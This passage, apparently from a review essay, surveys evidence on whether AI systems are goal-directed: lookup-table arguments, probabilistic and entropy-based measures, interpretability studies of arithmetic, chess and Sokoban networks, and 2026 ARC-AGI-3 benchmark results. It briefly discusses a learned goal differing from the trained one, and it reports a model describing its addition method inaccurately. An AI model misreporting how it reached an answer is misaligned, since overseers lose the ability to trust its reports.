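A common objection is that the machine couldn't exist, because its table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, as Ginsberg's did with the number of sensors. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2014 that any table small enough to exist could handle only a conversation too short to count as a Turing test. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the observable universe could hold about $10^{120}$ bits, if gravity can store information too. A judge who types at an ordinary speed needs about two minutes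 to type 400 letters. If each letter carries about one bit of information, those letters allow $2^{400}$, or about $10^{120}$, different inputs.

Shieber also compared the Turing test with interactive proofs, in which someone checks a claim by asking unpredictable questions. A machine that has memorised only a tiny fraction of the answers will almost certainly fail, so if it keeps answering sensibly, the judge can be nearly certain that it has a more general way of producing answers.

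The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson made a related argument in his 2011 essay "Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity". A program that could simulate a human conversation might grow only modestly with the conversation's length, while a lookup table would grow exponentially. Aaronson suggested that this difference might matter to what we mean by understanding as well as to what engineers can build.

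Block had already replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, which is enough for his claim about what intelligence means. Someone testing a real computer has little reason to worry about such a machine, because success in a long, unpredictable conversation is excellent evidence that the computer isn't using a complete table. But this evidence doesn't come from behaviour alone, because it depends on knowing how large the computer can be.

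A system that isn't a giant table is not necessarily goal-directed. Chapman's block-stacking program, which shares the name "Blockhead" with Block's machine, is neither.

### Turning the stance into a number

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a probability calculation. They call a system a device if they describe it by how it maps inputs to outputs, and an agent if they describe it by what it tries to achieve. An observer calculates how likely the behaviour would be under each kind of description. If both kinds seem equally plausible beforehand, then

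$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the average likelihood of the behaviour over all the agents that the observer considers, and $M_d$ is the average over all the devices.

In one test world, a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each agent aims for one balloon but sometimes makes mistakes. Each device chooses its next move based on what is in front of it and the direction of its last move. With six kinds of cell and four directions, there are 24 conditions and $4^{24}$, or about $3 \times 10^{14}$, possible lists of rules.

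Suppose the triangle is already moving up and makes ten more moves straight up, across empty floor, towards a distant red balloon. For an agent that wants the red balloon, every move is correct. The observer doesn't know how often agents make mistakes, and averaging over all possible error rates gives a likelihood of 1/11. Since red is only one of four goals, $M_g$ is about 1/44. Averaging over the devices gives $M_d$ = 1/286. Therefore, the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 87%.

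If the observer had considered 100 possible goals instead of four, the probability would be only about a fifth, although the triangle did the same thing. Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative, and this example shows how much the result can depend on the observer's assumptions.

The method also classifies systems by how best to predict them, not by whether they search. One example is the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program. The network plays well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short, so the intentional stance suits the network very well.

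### Measuring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) developed a measure that gives a score instead of a probability. The score reflects how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

For each level of success at the goal, they find the most random policy that reaches that level. These policies cover everything from a hopeless agent to a perfect one, while assuming as little as possible about how it behaves. They then pick whichever of them best predicts the system. For a policy $\pi$ and a goal $U$, the maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is

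$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi'$ is one of the model policies, $D$ is a decision, $\text{Pa}_D$ is the information available for that decision, and $|D|$ is the number of options. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over what the system actually does. Entropy measures randomness.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves one way. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model policy does the same, and the average logarithm of its predictions is

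$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50.$$

Random guessing gives $\log \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.69$, so the mouse scores 0.19. The same formula gives these scores for other mice:

| Behaviour | Score for "get the cheese" |
|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 |

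A mouse that always avoids cheese is as predictable as one that always finds it, which explains the odd-looking last row. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes this result can give such a mouse a negative score.

A mouse that always goes left is following a fixed rule, and it correctly scores zero on the measure of goal-directedness. But a mouse with two rules, "cheese on the left, go left" and "cheese on the right, go right", gets the maximum score. The measure can't distinguish it from a mouse that works out where to go, because the two behave identically. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to do something like spoil the cheese and see whether each mouse still goes to it.

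The score also depends on which goals the observer considers. If the set of goals is flexible enough, any system that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals that concern the system's effects, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, rather than the system's movements. Easy goals also provide less evidence. When the researchers enlarged the target area in a small grid world from one square to as many as four in each direction, the best policy's score for reaching the target fell, because more policies could do well by accident.

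### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A system can fail to reach a goal because it isn't really pursuing it, or because it isn't good enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

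$R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the result expected if the model fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. In a separate task, it only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers used the errors from the separate task to simulate how tall a tower the model should be able to build. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated ones 16.8 cm and the model's own 16.2 cm, the model's score would be 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

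They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs of each task. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then started building without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. Prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what it could have achieved.

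The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. A test with the Gemini models also indicated that long conversations weren't the main cause of the shortfall. But a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short. Persistence is also ambiguous, because some of the weaker models got stuck measuring the same block over and over, much like the wasp in the story. All eight models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

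A more recent test is closer to the devaluation experiments. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes shown to it in full as text. They first checked whether its performance depended on details that shouldn't matter. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. The model made more wrong moves when the maze was larger or had more walls.

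When a locked door was then placed in the way and its key elsewhere in the maze, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. With the door removed, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67% of runs, whereas a model with no preference would do so in about half.

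A useless key still attracted the model, although the model left it alone in most runs of the maze without a door. Its training text presumably contains many stories and games in which picking up a key is a good idea, so the attraction could be something like a habit. It could also be a cautious guess, since the instructions explained what keys and doors do. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't always distinguish a weak goal from a weak ability, so they also looked for a map and a plan inside the network.

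## Do trained networks hold general procedures or many special-case rules?

Arghal and colleagues found a rough map inside their maze-solving model, with approximate positions for the model and the goal. They read it with a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict some fact from a network's internal numbers. A probe can show that a network holds a piece of information, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the internal numbers and see whether the behaviour changes too. Several groups have done this with networks that do arithmetic, play chess, push boxes or write verse.

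### Training and the trained network

Training is a very general optimisation process, and the same method produces networks that play chess, translate text and recognise faces. But a trained network could still be a collection of special-case rules.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if anything. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't search. In a looser example, evolution gave plants useful reactions and gave people brains that make plans, sometimes for ends that evolution would never favour, such as having no children.

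If training produces a network that searches, the network's goal may differ from the one used in training. Suppose a network is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its behavior won't show which until it enters a maze with blue doors and red boxes.

By this definition, whether a network is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A network that isn't an optimiser could still contain a general procedure, such as carrying digits when adding numbers.

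### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence for special-case rules. It examines how language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Its main example is Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. Llama3-8B reads each whole number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits that carrying depends on.

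To find the parts of the model that do arithmetic, they used activation patching. They ran the model on one calculation, such as 226 − 68, but replaced the activity of one component with its activity during another, such as 21 + 17. If this made the first answer less likely or the second more likely, the component mattered. The components they found accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these prompts. Within the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. (A neuron here is a unit that computes one number, which then raises or lowers the scores of possible answers.)

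Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers is in a certain range. For each of the four basic operations, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons fitted at least one such pattern. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

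Such neurons can produce an exact answer together even though none of them can subtract. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results from 140 to 165. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third picks out 158.

This is closer to MYCIN, which added up evidence from separate rules, than to a lookup table or the standard method of adding digits and carrying. About 500,000 pairs of whole numbers have a sum of 1,000 or less, so 3,200 neurons storing one sum each could not cover them all.

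Two experiments tested whether the neurons produce the answers. In the first, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern, such as an even first number. On calculations that fitted the pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It generally fell less on calculations that didn't fit. In the second, they used only the numbers in a calculation and its correct answer to predict which neurons it would need. Switching those off reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of other neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, an older model, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they checked.

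The heuristics sometimes fail. Calculations that the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons, on average, than those it got right, but the neurons supported the correct answer slightly less strongly.

Nikankin and colleagues found similar results in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and the larger Llama3-70B. They warn that they could only look for patterns people would recognise, and that a model that reads digits one at a time might work differently. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) gives a similar account of how models compare measurements, but cautions that its methods don't uniquely identify the mechanism.

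Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, adds numbers using something between a bag of heuristics and the method taught in school. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how it adds 36 and 59. One group of features, which are patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, puts the sum at about 92. Another gives the last digit as 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

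When the researchers interfered with the last-digit features, the last digit of the answer changed, as this account predicts. The same features were also active when the model worked out a journal's year from its volume number, a task that didn't explicitly ask for addition. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the textbook method of carrying the 1, not the method the researchers found.

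### A learned algorithm

Small networks trained on only one kind of sum can learn a complete algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied addition that wraps round, as on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Their clock had 113 hours, which gives 12,769 pairs to add, and they trained a network on 30% of them. At first, it got only the training pairs right. Much later, it also learned to add the others, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

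The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations. It converts each number $a$ into the sine and cosine of an angle $wa$, where $w$ is $2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. It then combines the two numbers using standard identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score based on $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The cosine is 1 when $c$ is correct, because the rotations then cancel out.

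A single rotation speed may not separate the right answer clearly from the others. With $k = 1$, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. With $k = 52$, each hour is almost half a turn, and the same wrong answer scores −0.97. The network adds the scores from several speeds, and only the correct answer scores well at all of them.

To confirm this explanation, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's activity. Performance dropped when they removed the rotations the network used, but not when they removed the rest. The network's method has no goal and does no search, but it works for every pair, including pairs outside the training set.

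Networks can learn related methods for other problems. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a network learned to multiply on such a clock by turning multiplication into addition. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$. Adding the exponents gives $3^5$, which is 5 on this clock, the same as 2 × 6 = 12. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a network that uses the rotation method and gives its answers as images.

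Networks don't always learn the same procedure for the same sums. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes an alternative called the "pizza" algorithm and notes that one network can contain several algorithms at once.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to play chess without searching. They had the chess program Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. This produced about 15 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish more than 24 years. Their largest network, with 270 million adjustable numbers, learned to predict these estimates. It plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

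| Player | Searches during play? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's move-choosing network alone | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

On the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. In the tournament, it finished 412 rating points behind the version of Stockfish it had learned from. That gap corresponds to an expected score of about one point in twelve games.

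It also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves lead to an almost certain win, the network may start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and make no progress. Jonsson and Bäckström's robot, which replans after every action and flicks a light switch forever, has the same problem. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them looked overwhelmingly good, so the network's rating depended partly on search. The network's input also left out earlier positions, so they had to add a check to stop it from repeating a position and drawing by accident.

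Like Schoppers's universal plans, the network saves time during play because the search was done in advance. But it isn't a lookup table, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training set. Its results don't show whether it evaluates new positions with many rules of thumb or has learned to do some of Stockfish's lookahead internally.

### Looking ahead inside a chess network

The neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine similar to AlphaZero, looks ahead in at least some positions. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They switched off the engine's search and examined only the network that suggests moves, which has 109 million adjustable numbers.

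In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, changing its information about h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, whereas h4 shouldn't matter much if it chooses from the present position alone.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's. They then copied Leela's internal activity for one square from its run on the changed board into its run on the original. Copying the activity for the square where the third move ends, such as h4, typically had an effect large enough to reduce a 50% probability of the correct first move to 13%. Most other squares had far less effect.

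They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first's. The connection's strength is one of about 1.5 million numbers of its kind. In over 10% of puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect at least as large as cutting a probability from 50% to 18%. A probe identified the third move's square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random numbers.

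Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't, to select positions in which looking ahead was likely. They did not describe the full algorithm or test whether Leela compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela considers several lines and can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

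But the network doesn't always play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer, but the final output was a different move. Leela's look-ahead still worked in these positions, and its estimate of the outcome favoured the winning move in 97% of them. Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move.

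Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned a preference for safe play. When they changed the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. So a single network can contain both a general procedure and rules of thumb that override it. Safe play usually works in ordinary games but works badly in puzzles that require a sacrifice.

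### Plans for boxes and rhymes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They used small boards with four boxes. The network had no built-in world model or search method, but its design let it process each position three times before moving.

For every square, one probe could read whether the player would step there and from which direction, and another could read which way a box would leave the square. These predictions formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route was blocked, the network often replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network stand still for the first five turns, its plans improved.

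To test whether the network followed these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which it normally took, and a long one. They then added the pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the first step of the long route. When they did this in the network's last layer, it solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time. Random patterns of similar strength worked 27.8% of the time. In similar tests with a box's route, the success rates were 80.6% with the chosen patterns and 4.1% with random ones.

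No one programmed this search, so training alone can produce a goal-directed process. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in another kind of network and another simple game, but left open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Their network's layout matched the board square by square, which probably made planning easier to learn.

Anthropic's researchers found planning on a smaller scale when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green". In a test on 25 poems, the model ended the line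 with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

This is the pattern James described, because the ending stays fixed while the words leading to it change. But the plan covers only one line of verse. The researchers also reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Does a capable agent need a world model?

Each of these experiments examined the inside of a particular network. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead proved that if any agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, someone could work out from its choices how its environment behaves.

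In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a machine works 70% of the time and the agent has to use it 100 times. The agent can aim for "at most 40 successes" or "more than 40", and its first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent will choose "more than 40". If we keep raising the number, it will switch to "at most" at around 70. An observer can therefore estimate the machine's reliability from the agent's choices alone.

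Suppose the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, for goals with up to $n$ steps. If an action really leads to a particular result with probability $P$, then the observer's estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P}-P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an action that works half the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the maximum error is about 0.07 when $n = 101$ and 0.02 when $n = 1{,}001$. So an agent that can handle longer goals must contain a more accurate model. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need one, and Richens and colleagues proved that even its perfect choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

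The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations and fixed probabilities, that every situation is reachable from every other, and that the agent sees everything relevant. It also assumes that the agent doesn't choose at random. In an experiment with 20 situations and five actions, the method still recovered an accurate model from an agent that failed completely at some goals, as long as it did well on average.

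Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model of the world. But they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. A giant lookup table that gave good actions for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. Similarly, someone could redraw most of a town's useful roads from a complete table of turns. The theorem limits what an agent can do without information about its world, but the agent can store that information as a model or spread it across millions of rules.

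### What decides which solution training produces?

Whether a network memorises or learns a general method depends partly on the number of training examples, at least in small networks. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that memorising requires larger internal numbers with each extra example, whereas a general method doesn't. Training often penalises large internal numbers, so with enough examples it favours the general method. Under this theory, a network can also switch back. When researchers took a network that had learned the general method and trained it further on a small enough set of examples, it returned to memorising.

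The chess results fit this account. The larger networks that Ruoss and colleagues tested began to memorise their training data when it came from only 10,000 games, but not when it came from 100,000 or more.

But having many examples doesn't guarantee that a network will learn a neat algorithm. Pythia's training text presumably contained a huge number of sums, yet heuristics already accounted for most of its arithmetic early in training, and no better method replaced them. One likely reason is that it reads several digits as one symbol, which makes carrying hard to learn. Another is that sums are a tiny part of ordinary text, so a perfect method would hardly improve the model's overall score, whereas Nanda's network had only addition to learn.

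A network's design also affects what it can learn. The Sokoban network reuses the same layers to improve its plan, whereas a chess network like Leela has to finish its calculation in a fixed number of layers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier findings that even changing the training settings could lead to quite different mechanisms for the same kind of addition.

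Most of this evidence comes from small or specialised networks, and the language models in the arithmetic and rhyme studies date from 2024 or earlier. Larger models trained with more reinforcement learning may contain a different mixture of procedures and heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues also required the model to answer immediately after the equals sign. A model that can write out its working can carry digits from column to column in the text, even if it uses rules of thumb for each step.

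## Do current AI systems reach goals for which nobody gave them the steps?

It is easier to test how the newest models behave than to examine how they work internally. Researchers can give them a problem without telling them how to solve it. In ARC-AGI-3, the best-known test of this kind in 2026, the models aren't told most of the goal either.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the worked examples in Chollet's earlier ARC puzzles with small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The screen changes only when the player acts. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go".

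The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. A model receives only a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and then explains how to reply. So people still supply a final goal, but it has almost no content.

Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. Except on some first levels, random play should succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts.

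The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two finished every level on their first encounter. The common claim that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people finished each game, not that a typical person would finish them all.

Scores depend on efficiency. The foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful player needed for a level by the number the model needed, and squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so a model that finishes the first three levels with twice as many actions as a person gets

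$$\frac{1+2+3}{15} \times 0.25 = 10\%.$$

Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can think for any length of time between moves without losing points, so the score measures how much experience the model needs, in line with Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning.

### Pouring paint

One of the public games, cd82, shows a container and, at the top left, a picture. One key turns the container and another pours paint. The player wins a level by reproducing the picture, which requires lining up the container before dipping it. Planning would be fairly easy for someone who knew all this, but nobody tells the player that the picture is a target.

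The foundation studied 160 runs of two models from the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth step in cd82 and the key that poured paint by its sixth. It never inferred that it should use them together to copy the picture. In GPS's terms, it had found two operators but had no goal state to compare with the current state.

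In another game, Opus 4.7 found the right combination of moves, turning a piece and then placing it, but then pursued the wrong target and tracked a progress bar that didn't exist. GPT-5.5 guessed that a third game was the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves acting on that guess. Both models also mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Pong or Sokoban. These mistakes resemble the maze-solving model's pursuit of a useless key. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the benchmark and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

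At the end of July, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of cd82. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) then showed its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finishing all six levels. OpenAI had changed the harness so that the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next, but hadn't told the model anything about paint.

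### From 0.5% to 100%

The table gives the main 2026 scores. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. The last column shows results with the memory features that a model's developer provides.

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
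| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The first figure comes from a rescoring in April. At the launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the human standard was the second-best of ten players and that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. The April version of the paper uses a less demanding standard, close to the median successful player, and puts Opus 4.6 first. Neither lead means much, because if every game had five levels, a model could score about 0.5% by finishing the first level of four of the 55 games at human speed and failing everything else.

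The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December scores need more caution because they come from a short report published by a small technology news site (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), but they fit the earlier trend and show a similar gap between the two harnesses.

Many people exaggerated the rise by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the scores came from different harnesses and acknowledges that the site's first report made the same mistake. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for models released in the same year.

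### What the harness supplies

With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after every move. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. When the record gets too long, the harness condenses the older parts.

Using the Provider Adapter made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort on the standard harness. The best run with the adapter cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 on the standard harness, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly.

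The adapter contains no rules, targets or moves for any game, so the 37-point gap measures the value of memory, and the model still had to find the steps to the goal. People take such memory for granted when they play, but engineers had to build it into the system. The score reported for the model depends heavily on whether they include it.

Other harnesses supply more than memory. Researchers at Duke University built one for Opus 4.6 with three public games in mind. It raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another the model scored 0.0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that people had supplied a strategy that worked for some games but didn't transfer to others. Such a harness is a little like R1's rules, which worked for the orders DEC's experts had anticipated.

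Chollet made much the same distinction when OpenAI complained about the official score for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rejected harnesses containing knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, if testers report them clearly. OpenAI claimed 38.3% with those settings, almost five times the official 7.8%. But the title of OpenAI's own article mentions only a tripling, so the two figures probably don't cover the same games.

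### A world model in shorthand

Astra's notes partly show how it played. In one game, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Other notes recorded where objects were, what each control did, and which way the player was facing. Nobody had given Astra this notation. The notes amount to a small world model in shorthand, from which Astra could work out its next moves.

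ARC Prize also let Astra write and run programs. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for fighting and another to predict the patrols' movements. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened on the screen. Astra wrote its own search method for a game that came without instructions, whereas people had supplied the method in GPS, AlphaZero and MuZero. It still needed a harness that could run the code.

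With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

People are still far cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus small bonuses for finishing.

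### Were the games really new?

A model might not need to discover the steps if its training had included thousands of similar games. This may have happened with ARC's earlier puzzles. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved one of them, it referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those colours match ARC's code, but the testers hadn't mentioned the code or the name of the benchmark. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training.

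For ARC-AGI-3, it therefore published only 25 games, kept 110 private, and deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them. This rules out memorising the answers, but a company could still generate large numbers of games in the same style and train on those.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was the first record-holder whose developers could have known the format in advance. Its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

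Preparation can greatly improve a system's results. Tufa Labs won a small preview contest in 2025 with 12.58%, using a network that learned which actions would change the screen. The lab won the 2026 contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from the runner-up, puts second place 1.4 points behind. The contestants had months to build systems for this kind of game, so a high score doesn't by itself prove that a system can handle any unfamiliar problem.

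The low launch scores are also ambiguous, because the games require players to make sense of a picture too. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose official score was 0.40%, averaged 29 steps per level on these versions, while people averaged 47. This suggests that some of the difficulty was visual, although the text may also have made the games harder for people. The foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 could solve some games from the same screens with Duke's harness. But that harness let the model use programs to extract information from its record of earlier screens, so it may have helped the model interpret the screens as well as plan.

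Even so, the later results aren't trivial. A list of moves for the public games would be useless in the private ones, and even a model that has practised on similar games must work out each new game's rules and goal. However, the foundation doesn't regard Astra as artificial general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and each has a definite end.

### Work that takes people days

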